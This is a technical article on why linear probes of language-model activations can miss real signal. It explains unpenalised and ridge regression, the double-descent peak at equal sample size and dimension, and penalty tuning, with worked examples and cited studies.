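# False negatives from linear probes: how ridge regression and cross-validation can hide signal in model activations

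## Linear probes and what "no linear signal" claims

A linear probe is a linear regression or linear classifier that researchers train to read a property off the internal activations of a neural network. The property might be a word's part of speech, the truth of a sentence or the latitude of a city. Probes are a standard tool of interpretability, the study of what networks learn and how they compute. If a probe predicts the property well on new texts, the activations contain information about it in a form that a linear model can read. Researchers have often concluded from a probe's failure that the network does not represent the property, or does not represent it linearly. Failure is much weaker evidence than success, because a regression can fail even when the data contain a strong linear signal.

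### How a probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. The model's architecture fixes the vector's length, d, which is 4,096 in Meta's Llama-3-8B. To build a probe, a researcher collects n texts with known labels, runs the model on each, stores one activation per text and fits a linear function from activations to labels. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical case: Bürger and colleagues recorded activations while models processed true and false statements, then trained a linear classifier to tell the two apart. In small models such as Llama-3-8B, the middle layers gave the best predictions.

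The probe's prediction is a weighted sum of the activation's d numbers plus a constant. Ordinary least squares picks the weights with the smallest squared error on the training examples. If d exceeds n, infinitely many sets of weights usually fit the training data exactly, so most regression probes add a penalty on large weights. The usual choice is ridge regression, which (for centred data) sets

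w = (XᵀX/n + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy/n.

Here X is the n × d matrix of training activations, y holds the labels, I is the identity matrix and λ is the ridge penalty. A larger λ pulls the weights closer to zero. In the Python library scikit-learn, the corresponding penalty is alpha, which equals nλ. As λ goes to zero, ridge becomes the ridgeless probe, which is ordinary least squares when there are enough examples and the exact fit with the smallest weights when d exceeds n. Much of a probe's behaviour depends on the aspect ratio γ = d/n, the ratio of dimensions to examples.

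Researchers usually choose λ by cross-validation on the training data. They set aside part of the training set, fit the probe on the rest with each candidate λ, measure the error on the part set aside, and repeat with other parts. They then use the λ with the lowest average error. Generalized cross-validation (GCV) replaces the repeated fitting with a formula. *World Properties without World Models* (2026), for example, uses scikit-learn's RidgeCV routine to choose λ this way from twenty values between 0.01 and 1,000.

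The effect of a given λ on a probe depends on how the activations vary. Their covariance matrix has d principal directions, and its eigenvalues, together called the spectrum, are the variances along those directions. Ridge multiplies the least-squares weight along each principal direction by s/(s + λ), where s is the variance of the training activations along that direction. With λ = 1, a direction with variance 9 keeps 90% of its weight, and one with variance 0.01 keeps about 1%. The effect of ridge therefore also depends on alignment, meaning whether the property lies along high-variance or low-variance directions.

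### How a score can fall below zero

For numerical targets, the usual score is held-out R², which is one minus the ratio of the probe's mean squared error on new data to the variance of the target. A perfect probe scores 1, and a constant guess at the mean scores 0. R² can be negative here because, despite its name, it is not computed as a square.

A probe can find the signal and still have a negative R² because its outputs are on the wrong scale. Suppose four new texts have the targets 1, −1, 1 and −1, with mean 0 and variance 1. A probe that outputs 3, −1, 0 and −2 has squared errors of 4, 0, 1 and 1. Their mean is 1.5, so R² is −0.5, which is worse than guessing zero every time. The outputs still correlate with the targets at 0.80. Classification probes are often scored by AUROC, which depends only on the order of the outputs. It is the probability that a random positive example scores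 above a random negative one, and 0.5 is chance. Both positives here, at 3 and 0, score above both negatives, at −1 and −2, so the AUROC is 1.

### The best linear predictor and the fitted one

A claim that activations contain "no linear signal" concerns the population R², the share of the target's variance that the best linear predictor would explain given unlimited data. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) defines the positive claim for a fixed model, layer, property and distribution of inputs. The property has a linear representation if some choice of weights and a constant keeps the expected loss within a set tolerance. This definition doesn't involve a training set or the ridge penalty λ, so denying a linear representation means claiming that no choice of weights and constant meets that tolerance. A fitted probe tests only one choice,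 so poor predictions from it don't rule out a linear signal, although good predictions on enough new data would establish one.

The gap between the two quantities has an exact form. Write w\* for the best weights, ŵ for the fitted ones and Σ for the covariance matrix of the activations. For centred data, a target of variance 1 and a large test set,

held-out R² = population R² − (ŵ − w\*)ᵀ Σ (ŵ − w\*).

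The subtracted term is the reduction in R² caused by estimating the weights from a finite sample. It is never negative, so held-out R² gives a lower bound on population R². Because the term has no upper limit, this bound is sometimes too loose to be useful.

Suppose a probe's inputs are d = 4,096 independent Gaussian features, each with variance 1, so the spectrum is flat. The target also has variance 1, and the best linear predictor explains 20% of it, so the population R² is 0.20 and the noise variance is 0.80. We fit a ridgeless probe to n = 8,192 examples, twice as many as there are dimensions (γ = 0.5). For Gaussian features, estimation error is expected to lower R² from its population value by the noise variance times d/(n − d − 1), or about 0.80. The expected held-out R² is therefore 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60.

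Held-out R² can be negative even when the signal is stronger. With a population R² of 0.50 and 6,144 examples, the same arithmetic gives −0.50. As n approaches d, the ridgeless error grows without bound. *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning* (2025) shows this for a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, where the best linear predictor would explain 91% of the target.

Too large a penalty causes a less obvious failure. It shrinks the weights towards zero, and a predictor with zero weights misses the whole signal, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes for the same model. In the example with 4,096 features, the probe then loses the entire 0.20 and scores 0, as it would if the features were unrelated to the target. Both failures are spurious nulls, meaning results at or below chance even though the population R² is clearly above zero.

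Some probing studies do have fewer training examples than dimensions. The original probe in *Before the Choice* (2026), a study of whether language models represent continuations they have not chosen, had 2,625 training examples in 5,376 dimensions. In a later experiment in the same study, the score on a control task was 0.394 with about 218 training examples, 0.621 with 421 and 0.752 with 852. Someone who stopped at 218 would have reported a much weaker signal. Small samples are sometimes enough, though. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), probes trained on 144 activations detected an artificial change to a model's internal state, and at two later layers they made no errors on held-out data. The change was crude, since a random direction had replaced the activation at three token positions. How much data a probe needs depends on how strong the signal is, which is usually what the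 researcher is trying to find out.

### Four reasons for a failed probe

A linear probe may score at chance for any of four reasons. The activations may contain no information about the property. They may contain it in a nonlinear form. The researcher may have picked the wrong target, a property close to the one that the network encodes but not linear in it. Or the estimator may have failed to find a linear signal that is present. The population R² for the chosen target is well above zero only in this last case, and only then will more data or a better penalty let the linear probe find the signal.

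Some properties are encoded nonlinearly. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists circles for days of the week and months of the year, spirals for numbers in two-digit addition, and concentric shells for token position in a recurrent network. A linear probe can miss such information completely. For example, suppose two independent coordinates a and b are each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the property is their product ab. The product has zero correlation with either coordinate, so a linear probe's population R² is exactly 0, even though multiplying a and b recovers the property.

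The best-known reversal of a negative probing result depended on this kind of product. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on transcripts of moves from Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 grid. Without being given the rules or the board, the network learned to name a legal next move with an error rate of 0.01%. Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's 512-dimensional activations. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, compared with 27 to 29% for probes on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes got the error down to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

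*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) kept the network and the linear probe but changed the labels to whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

| Probe and labels | Accuracy across layers |
|---|---|
| Always guess the most likely colour | 61.8% |
| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2–75.0% |
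| Nonlinear: black, white, empty | 63.4–98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9–99.6% |

Adding the probe's directions to the activations also changed the network's predicted moves to match the edited board, which is evidence that the network uses this encoding. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports a linear encoding of the board too, even in a one-layer version. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) again reached 99% accuracy from the current player's point of view.

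This failure is an example of the product case above. If "mine" is coded as +1 and "yours" as −1, and the turn as +1 for black and −1 for white, then a disc's colour is ownership times turn. Ownership is linear in the activations, but the turn flips with every move, so colour is close to invisible to a linear probe. "Nonlinear encoding" and "wrong target" can therefore describe the same activations, and which description fits depends on the property the researcher probed for. Nanda and colleagues called this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". The original measurement is still valid, since colour is hard to read linearly, but it doesn't show that the board state is encoded nonlinearly.

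Nothing here suggests that the estimator failed. Nanda and colleagues' linear probes converged after around 100,000 training samples in 512 dimensions, an aspect ratio of about 0.005, and relabelling the same activations was enough to fix the result. In a spurious null, the target is already right and the encoding is linear, so relabelling would not help.

### How surveys read negative results

Early probing papers openly inferred from a probe's failure that the information was missing. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) quotes one group that took low accuracy to suggest that the hidden state did not represent the information, and another that concluded that if no classifier could predict a property, it was not encoded, or at least not usefully. Belinkov also wrote that the effect of the probing dataset's size and composition was "not well studied".

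Recent interpretations of failed probes are more careful, but most don't consider the estimator. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) summarises Belinkov's survey as treating a failed probe as "weak evidence of absence" (Braun's phrase), which rules out only a linear readout of the property at the place in the network where the researcher looked. Even this claim is too strong, because the probe with an R² of −0.60 fails on a property that is linearly decodable by construction.

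Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give two readings of low accuracy: the information is absent, or the probe is not expressive enough. They also list concluding "not encoded" from low accuracy as an inappropriate use of probing. That advice is sound, but "not expressive enough" suggests trying a more flexible probe, and a linear probe short of data already has more parameters than the data can determine. Comparing linear and nonlinear probes can also mislead, because a nonlinear probe with well-chosen regularisation may beat a badly penalised linear one even when the property's encoding is perfectly linear. None of their six standards for probing studies concerns sample size, dimension or penalty. The closest is to report stability across random seeds and data splits, which would expose an erratic probe but not one that an excessive penalty shrinks to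 almost zero every time.

The same gap appears in other work. The survey by Lee and colleagues attributes failures to the model, the layer, the property and the inputs, and treats the Othello case as a lesson about choosing properties. *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?* (2026), a study of protein language models, states in advance that a near-zero ridge R² is not evidence of no dependence, because the dependence may be nonlinear. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) comes closer to addressing the fitting procedure. It notes that researchers have paid little attention to whether regularisation affects a probe's ability to find directions the network uses, which is a separate question from whether the probe can predict at all.

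*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) does consider the estimator as a possible cause of weak results. It studies probes for social bias and points out that a weak result may mean either an unbiased model or an underpowered detector. In one example, an auditor probes the same model on three datasets. The probe scores an AUROC of 1.0 on sentence pairs that differ only in a gendered word, 0.70 on a realistic corpus where about seven in ten sentences mention no demographic attribute, and 0.55 on a hundred sentences with sparser markers. At that sample size, 0.55 is indistinguishable from chance. Hai and Li recommend reporting such results as "underpowered" rather than "unbiased".

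## Why an unpenalised probe fails worst when samples and dimensions are equal

With 8,192 examples in 4,096 dimensions, the running example's ridgeless probe has an expected R² of −0.60. It would score −0.21 with 1,000 examples and −7.9 with 4,500. The score is worst where n equals d because least squares inverts the covariance matrix of its training data.

### How least squares amplifies noise

Along each principal direction of the training data, least squares sets the weight to the covariance between the activations and the target, divided by the variance of the activations. If that variance is s and the noise in the target has variance σ², then with n training samples the noise contributes about σ√(s/n) to the covariance. Dividing by s gives a weight error of about σ/√(sn), so a direction with s = 0.01 gets ten times the error of a direction with s = 1.

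In the running example every direction has a true variance of 1, but variances in a finite sample differ from the true ones. Among thousands of directions, some will vary very little in the sample by chance. In 1967 the mathematicians Volodymyr Marchenko and Leonid Pastur worked out how far the sample variances spread. If the true variances are all 1 and both n and d are large, the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix fill the interval

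[(1 − √γ)², (1 + √γ)²].

This interval runs from 0.64 to 1.45 with 100,000 examples, from 0.086 to 2.9 with 8,192, and from 0.002 to 3.8 with 4,500. When n equals d, its lower end is zero. New activations still have a variance of 1 along the directions that hardly varied in the sample, so errors in the probe's weights along those directions cause equally large errors in its predictions.

The squared weight errors, σ²/(ns), sum over all d directions to σ²γ times the average of 1/s. Under the Marchenko–Pastur law, that average is 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 at n = 8,192 and about 11 at n = 4,500. Errors in the estimated weights therefore add σ²γ/(1 − γ) to the probe's squared error.

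With fewer examples than dimensions, d − n of the eigenvalues are exactly zero, and the ridgeless probe puts no weight on the corresponding directions. The nonzero eigenvalues move away from zero again as n falls. At n = 1,000 they lie between 1.05 and 9.1, so the probe amplifies noise much less than it does at n = d. However, it misses any signal in the 3,096 directions for which it has no data.

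### How many examples it takes to beat a constant guess

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, give the limiting error for both cases. Let the features be independent with variance 1, the signal have variance r² and the noise have variance σ². As n and d grow in proportion, the ridgeless probe's mean squared error on new data tends to

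- σ²/(1 − γ) when γ < 1, that is, with more examples than dimensions;
- r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²γ/(γ − 1) when γ > 1, with fewer.

The term r²(1 − 1/γ) is the signal the probe misses. The error goes to infinity as γ approaches 1 from either side. In the running example, r² is 0.20, σ² is 0.80 and the target's variance is 1, so held-out R² is one minus the error, which equals 0.20 minus the two losses in this table.

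| Examples (n) | γ | Signal missed | Error from noise in the weights | Held-out R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41 | 0.195 | 0.020 | −0.015 |
| 1,000 | 4.1 | 0.151 | 0.258 | −0.21 |
| 2,048 | 2.0 | 0.100 | 0.800 | −0.70 |
| 4,000 | 1.02 | 0.005 | 33.3 | −33 |
| 4,500 | 0.91 | 0 | 8.11 | −7.9 |
| 8,192 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.800 | −0.60 |
| 20,000 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.206 | −0.006 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.034 | 0.17 |

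The row for 20,000 examples is probably the most misleading in practice. Its score of −0.006, from nearly five examples per dimension, looks like a clean negative result, whereas a researcher who saw −7.9 would know that something had gone wrong with the fit. Yet a fifth of the target's variance is linearly predictable.

The break-even point has a simple form. With more examples than dimensions, held-out R² is positive when σ²/(1 − γ) is less than the target's variance. If that variance is 1, then σ² is one minus the population R², and the condition becomes

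1 − population R² < 1 − γ.

So γ must be smaller than the population R², which means that

n > d / population R².

In the running example, the threshold for matching a constant guess is 4,096/0.20 = 20,480 examples. It would be 8,192 if the population R² were 0.50, and 81,920 if it were 0.05. To reach an R² of 0.10, half the population value of 0.20, the probe needs 36,864 examples.

Real activations have far from equal variances, but this doesn't help the unpenalised probe. Least squares makes the same predictions after any invertible linear transformation of the features, so rescaling directions has no effect as long as n exceeds d. Hastie and colleagues therefore state the first formula for any covariance matrix whose eigenvalues are bounded away from zero. With fewer examples than dimensions, the error does depend on the eigenvalues and on how the true coefficients align with the eigenvectors.

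*Pretty Linear Liars* used an unpenalised probe to predict people's birth years, scaled to variance 1, from 4,096-dimensional activations of Llama-2-7B. Trained on 80% of 8,000 prompts (γ = 0.64), the probe had a squared error of 0.05 on its training data and 0.38 on the other 20%. In theory, the training error is σ²(1 − γ), because the probe fits part of the noise, so held-out error should be 1/(1 − γ)², or 7.7, times as large. The measured factor is 7.6. The signal was strong enough that held-out R² was still about 0.62. But both errors imply a σ² of about 0.14, so a linear probe with unlimited data would explain about 86% of the variance.

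### When more data makes the probe worse

In the running example, adding examples lowers the expected score until their number reaches the threshold at 4,096. Hastie and colleagues show that this happens whenever the signal is no stronger than the noise, which means a population R² of 0.5 or less. In that case, if the features are independent, an unpenalised probe with fewer examples than dimensions always does worse than guessing the mean. It comes closest to the mean's score when it has almost no data, because its weights are then close to zero.

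Stronger signals give a less regular curve. If the population R² is 0.80, the same formulas give an expected R² of 0.20 at 2,048 examples, 0 at 3,072, and negative values between 3,072 and 5,120. A researcher who found a modest result with 2,000 examples and doubled the sample to confirm it would see the result disappear.

Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, simulated an even stronger signal, with 1,000 features, a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01. As he added examples, the average test error over 50 trials fell, rose to a peak at n = 1,000, then fell again. By the formulas, the first minimum is at about 900 examples, so even with a signal this strong, adding the last hundred or so examples before the threshold increases the test error.

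Nakkiran explains the rise by considering the effect of adding one example when n is just below d. Almost all of the new activation vector lies in the space that earlier examples already span, and only a small component points in a new direction. The probe must now fit one more label exactly, and it can do so only by adjusting its weight in that new direction. Because the component is small, the weight must be large, and it mostly reflects noise in the labels. In his simplified case, the first d − 1 examples form a matrix whose non-zero singular values (the square roots of the eigenvalues of XᵀX) all equal d. Adding one more random example reduces the smallest to around 1.

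Training error does not reveal this failure. *Large deviations for linear regressions* (2026) points out that at the threshold, least squares fits the observed data perfectly but its coefficient estimate becomes singular, and that a penalty turns the singularity into a smooth crossover.

### Whether the peak depends on Gaussian features

Language-model activations are neither Gaussian nor independent, so the formulas might seem to describe an artificial case. Holzmüller (2020), in *On the Universality of the Double Descent Peak in Ridgeless Regression*, proved a lower bound that needs neither assumption and holds at any finite n and d. The expected error that label noise causes in a ridgeless probe is at least

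- σ²d/(n + 1 − d) when n ≥ d;
- σ²n/(d + 1 − n) when n ≤ d.

The proof requires the target and the features to have finite second moments, the features' second-moment matrix to be invertible, and the data matrix to have full rank. It also requires the target's noise variance to be at least σ² for every activation.

With the running example's noise and 4,500 examples, this lower bound on the error from noise is 8.09, close to the expected 8.13 for Gaussian features. With 20,000 examples the bound is 0.206, so the expected R² would still be below zero for any features that meet the conditions. At n = d the bound is σ²d, or about 3,277. For Gaussian features, the expected error is infinite at n = d and when n is one more or one less than d.

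Holzmüller also tried to avoid the problem by training neural networks to produce features with as little noise-induced error as possible. The results supported his hypothesis that features spread evenly over a sphere minimise this error, but their expected error is still infinite at the threshold.

One of the assumptions is awkward for probing. The text often fixes the label completely, as when a statement is either true or false, and then there may be no random noise for a given activation. Holzmüller's bound gives no guarantee in that case. Schaeffer and colleagues fill the gap in *Divergence at the Interpolation Threshold* (2023) and in a longer account, ICLR Blogposts' *Double Descent Demystified*. They use only linear algebra, and they treat as an error whatever the best linear model fails to fit. This can be random noise, a nonlinear part of the relationship, or the effect of a feature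 missing from the data. The test error diverges when three conditions hold together:

1. The training features have small but non-zero singular values, meaning that they barely vary in some directions.
2. The test examples do vary along those directions.
3. The best linear model makes errors on the training data that the fit can absorb through those directions.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on one synthetic dataset and three real ones, which covered Californian housing, diabetes and life expectancy. The test error of least squares spiked at the threshold in all four. They then removed one condition at a time by deleting the small singular values, projecting the test examples onto the leading directions, or replacing the targets with the best linear model's predictions. Each change shrank or removed the spike.

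For probes, the third condition means that even labels with no randomness can produce the peak if the property is only partly linear in the activations. A perfectly linear property produces no peak. With independent features, a ridgeless probe for such a property has an expected R² of n/d, which rises steadily to 1 at the threshold. False negatives are therefore most likely for weakly encoded properties, where a negative result is also easiest to believe.

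*Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent* (2023) describes data models in which the peak can also occur when examples outnumber dimensions, so a gap between n and d doesn't rule the problem out.

### Why a wider model can look worse

The same formulas apply when researchers compare models. They usually hold n fixed and let d vary, training probes on the same labelled texts for a small model with short activation vectors and a large model with long ones.

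Suppose there are 5,000 training texts, and the best linear predictor explains 40% of the target's variance in a small model with d = 1,024 and 60% in a large one with d = 4,096. With independent features, an unpenalised probe would score about 0.25 on the small model and −1.2 on the large one. Someone who relied on these scores alone would conclude that the property disappears with scale, even though the larger model encodes it more strongly.

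This problem may have occurred in research on predicting brain activity from language-model activations. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that in earlier work the gains from larger models levelled off for LLaMA-33B and OPT-175B, which the researchers in that work attributed to overfitting caused by larger hidden sizes. But larger hidden sizes don't always hurt, even with little data. In *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (2023), larger models tended to beat smaller ones with as little as an hour of brain recordings.

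Research on safety probes gives stronger evidence that wider models are not generally harder to probe. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on 20 models with between 32 and a million labels each, and found that larger models had lower error and needed fewer labels. On the task of judging whether statements are true, a probe that read all layers of Qwen2.5 needed 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its best error on the 0.5-billion-parameter version, but only 240 on the 72-billion-parameter version. Their single-layer linear probes, which were penalised logistic regressions, broadly followed the same pattern. Wu and Wei also scored by AUROC, which is unaffected by errors of scale. The loss in the 5,000-text example comes from pairing a wide model with an unpenalised regression, so a different estimator may avoid it.

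### The learner-corpora study

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) ran an experiment in which n and d were nearly equal, the case where theory predicts that an unpenalised probe does worst. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, they tested whether embedding models, which turn texts into vectors, represent how well a language learner writes. They collected 6,049 learner texts in seven languages, each with a proficiency level, and trained several kinds of probe on every fifth layer of seven models. They held out 20% of the texts for testing, which left about 4,839 for training.

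The score was quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement between predicted and true levels and penalises large misses more heavily than small ones. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table gives scores averaged over layers for the three linear probes, tested on texts from the same corpora as the training texts.

| Model | d | γ | Linear regression | Ordinal regression | Logistic regression |
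|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 0.3B | 768 | 0.16 | 0.610 | 0.571 | 0.571 |
| E5-Large 0.6B | 1,024 | 0.21 | 0.588 | 0.581 | 0.536 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1,024 | 0.21 | 0.624 | 0.629 | 0.626 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2,560 | 0.53 | 0.630 | 0.665 | 0.659 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4,096 | 0.85 | 0.531 | 0.647 | 0.683 |
| E5-Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 0.85 | 0.459 | 0.509 | 0.534 |
| Llama-Nemotron 8B | 4,096 | 0.85 | 0.486 | 0.538 | 0.583 |

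(The study reports identical scores throughout for Gemma's ordinal and logistic probes, which may be a copying error.)

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan noticed that Qwen3 8B seemed to do worse on average than Qwen3 4B, and traced this to the unusually poor linear regression probe. Without that probe, the 8B model's average was 0.002 higher than the 4B model's.

The pattern across models suggests that the peak explains linear regression's poor results. Linear regression roughly matches or beats the other two probes on the narrow models, falls behind at 2,560 dimensions, and is clearly the worst on every model with 4,096. The signal can't be missing from the 8B model's activations, because a logistic probe trained on them scored 0.683, the highest figure in the table.

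If the best linear predictor explained 60% of the variance at every width, a strictly unpenalised probe would have an expected agreement of roughly 0.70, 0.59 and 0.32 on the three Qwen3 models. The measured scores fall much less. One likely reason is that the "linear regression" was in fact scikit-learn's ridge routine with alpha = 1. That corresponds to a λ of about 0.0002, which has almost no effect along directions with much larger variance but restrains the weights along low-variance ones.

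The regression probe reached 0.677 on the best layer of Qwen3 8B, far above its average of 0.531, even though n and d are the same at every layer. A fixed alpha acts more strongly on layers with small activations, so it may have prevented the failure at some layers but not others. The study doesn't report activation scale, so this can't be checked.

The peak is therefore a plausible explanation, but it is untested because Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan varied neither the number of training texts nor alpha. Varying either would be an easy test. If the peak is responsible, a larger alpha should close most of the gap between the regression probe and the other linear probes, and training on only half of the texts might also raise the regression probe's score.

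## How the ridge penalty and the spectrum shape the learning curve

A well-chosen ridge penalty removes the peak at n = d. With 4,500 examples, it raises the running example's expected held-out R² from −7.9 to 0.037. The population R² is 0.20, so the probe still misses most of the signal, and its score looks like a null result.

### The effective penalty

Ridge's shrinkage factor, s/(s + λ), depends on the sample variance s. Sample variances differ from the true ones, and random matrix theory accounts for the difference with a single number. When n and d are large, a ridge probe shrinks the signal as if it knew the true covariance matrix Σ but used a larger penalty, κ. This effective penalty solves

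λ = κ(1 − df₁(κ)/n), where df₁(κ) = tr Σ(Σ + κI)⁻¹.

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Here it is the sum of s/(s + κ) over all d principal directions, where s is now the true variance along each direction. A direction contributes almost 1 if its variance is far above κ and almost 0 if far below. So df₁, called the effective degrees of freedom, measures how many directions the probe effectively fits.

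*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) interprets κ as the probe's resolution. The probe learns directions with variance well above κ and misses those with variance well below it. More examples lower κ. If the kth largest variance is proportional to k⁻ᵃ and λ is negligible, κ falls as n⁻ᵃ, so a probe trained on n examples learns roughly the top n directions, up to a constant factor.

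Even a probe with no penalty can have a large κ. With 1,000 examples, the ridgeless probe in the running example fits the equivalent of 1,000 of the 4,096 directions, so 4,096/(1 + κ) = 1,000 and κ is about 3.1. On average, the probe keeps only 24% of each true weight.

For a positive λ, a researcher can estimate both df₁ and κ from the training activations, without labels. Replacing the true variances with the sample variances and κ with λ in the formula for df₁ gives nearly the same value. Dividing λ by 1 − df₁/n then gives κ.

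### The error law

With w\* for the best weights and σ² for the noise variance, the probe's squared error on new data is approximately

error = [κ² w\*ᵀΣ(Σ + κI)⁻²w\* + σ²] / (1 − df₂(κ)/n), where df₂(κ) = tr Σ²(Σ + κI)⁻².

The first term in the numerator is the signal that the probe loses to shrinkage. For a direction with variance s, the probe loses a fraction (κ/(s + κ))² of the direction's contribution to the target's variance, which is close to 1 when s is far below κ. The second term is the noise that no linear probe can predict.

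The denominator accounts for overfitting. Like df₁, df₂ counts fitted directions, but it squares each direction's contribution. As df₂ approaches n, the denominator approaches zero and the error grows without bound. The denominator divides both the lost signal and the noise, because signal that the probe can't fit acts like extra noise in the training labels.

When λ = 0, the law reproduces the unpenalised results. If n exceeds d, then κ = 0 and df₂ = d, so the law gives σ²/(1 − γ). If n is below d and the features are independent with variance 1, then κ = γ − 1, and the law gives the unpenalised formula for this case.

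Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, prove a more general version for n and d growing in proportion. The target need not be linear in the features, but the features must be linear mixtures of independent variables with bounded moments, and their variances must stay away from zero and infinity. Moakher, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization in Representation Models via Random Matrix Theory*, derive a similar law for linear readouts from any fixed representation, including the middle layers of a pretrained network. They instead assume that any smoothly changing function of the activations stays close to its mean. Activations from real text might violate both papers' assumptions, so the law's accuracy for language-model probes has to be tested empirically.

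### The running example with the best penalty

If the features have variance 1 and the signal favours no direction over another, the best λ is (d/n)/SNR, where SNR is the ratio of signal variance to noise variance. Patil and colleagues credit this result to Dobriban and Wager (2018). In the running example the SNR is 0.20/0.80 = 0.25, so the best λ is 4d/n. scikit-learn's alpha is nλ, so the best alpha is 4d = 16,384 at every sample size.

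With this penalty the error law simplifies, and held-out R² becomes 0.20 × df₁/d.

| Examples (n) | Best λ | κ | df₁ | Held-out R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 164 | 205 | 20 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 16.4 | 20.3 | 190 | 0.009 |
| 4,500 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 760 | 0.037 |
| 8,192 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1,220 | 0.060 |
| 20,000 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 2,140 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 3,500 | 0.17 |

The tuned probe's expected score is never negative and rises steadily with more training examples. It needs 18,432 examples to reach an R² of 0.10, exactly half as many as the unpenalised probe. But even with tuning, a probe trained on 1,000 examples produces outputs that correlate with the target at about 0.10, which is too weak to distinguish reliably from zero on a test set of a few hundred examples.

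In some ways this null result is more misleading than a score of −7.9, because it doesn't look like a bad fit. The tuned probe shrinks its weights almost to zero and scores 0.009, much as it would if the activations contained no signal.

When n is much smaller than d, the tuned score is roughly (n/d) × (population R²)², so it understates weak signals proportionally more than strong ones. Halving the population R² cuts the score to about a quarter.

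Tuning the penalty also changes the earlier comparison of a small and a large model, whose population R² values are 0.40 and 0.60. With the best penalties, their probes would score 0.29 and 0.31 instead of 0.25 and −1.2. The large model now scores higher, but only by 0.02, compared with a population gap of 0.20.

### Whether more data always helps a tuned probe

*Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) proves that, under the best ridge penalty, the expected error never rises when the sample grows by one example. The proof assumes independent Gaussian features of equal variance and a linear target with constant noise. Under those assumptions, the result holds for every sample size n, number of features d and noise level.

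The proof depends on the singular values of the training matrix X. With the best alpha, each direction adds σ²/(t² + alpha) to the expected error, where t is a singular value of X. Adding a row to X can't reduce any singular value, so it can't increase the expected error. Nakkiran and colleagues also proved that more data never hurts if alpha is larger than the best value. Setting alpha too high therefore lowers the score but doesn't bring back the peak.

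A similar theorem holds for width. If a model's d features are random combinations of a larger set of independent features, the error at the best ridge penalty never rises as d grows. Real language models of different sizes aren't related in this way, but the theorem shows that more width doesn't necessarily hurt a probe.

More data can increase even a tuned probe's expected error when some directions are noisier than others. Nakkiran and colleagues constructed a two-dimensional example in which 98% of examples lie along one axis and have no noise, while the rest lie along the other and have targets of +20 or −20 at random. With the best penalty, the expected error is below 8.157 with one training example and above 8.179 with two. The same penalty applies to the clean direction and the noisy one, and a second example makes it more likely that the training data include both. The error rises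 by only about 0.3%, so the example is more important as a limit on the theorem than as a practical concern for probes.

For Gaussian features with unequal variances, Nakkiran and colleagues conjectured that tuned ridge never gets worse with more data, and numerical checks supported the conjecture. Patil and Du (2023), in *Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization*, proved it in the limit where n and d grow in proportion. Their proof covers non-Gaussian features and nonlinear targets, but assumes a fixed signal-to-noise ratio and variances within fixed bounds.

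Patil and Du prove that the best ridge probe's error can't rise as n grows. Their proof averages the weights of unpenalised probes fitted to every subset of k training examples. With the best choice of k, this average has the same error as the best ridge probe. For any fixed d/k, the average's error can't rise as n grows, so the error of the best average can't rise either. Patil and colleagues later extended the result to test data from a different distribution.

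### What goes wrong when λ stays fixed

These theorems assume that the researcher chooses the best penalty for each sample size. Suppose the researcher tunes λ on a pilot of 1,000 examples, gets 16.4, and keeps that value for the full study. As n grows, κ approaches λ, and the probe still divides every weight by about 17. Held-out R² then levels off at 0.022. The outputs eventually correlate with the target at 0.45, the best any linear probe can do, so the low R² would come entirely from the scale of the outputs.

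A fixed alpha avoids this plateau, because λ = alpha/n shrinks as the sample grows. The researcher should therefore carry over the alpha of 16,384 rather than the λ of 16.4.

A fixed λ that is too small brings back the bump. With λ = 0.1, the running example's expected R² is −0.19 at 1,000 examples, about −0.77 near 3,700 and 0.04 at 20,000. Patil and colleagues prove that, for independent features, one component of the error peaks at d/n = 1 + λ. By their formulas, this component is the error from noise, although they call it the lost signal in their theorem. A pronounced bump therefore requires substantial noise. Very small penalties hardly help. At n = d, scikit-learn's default alpha of 1 still gives an expected R² of about −25.

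### How unequal variances change the result

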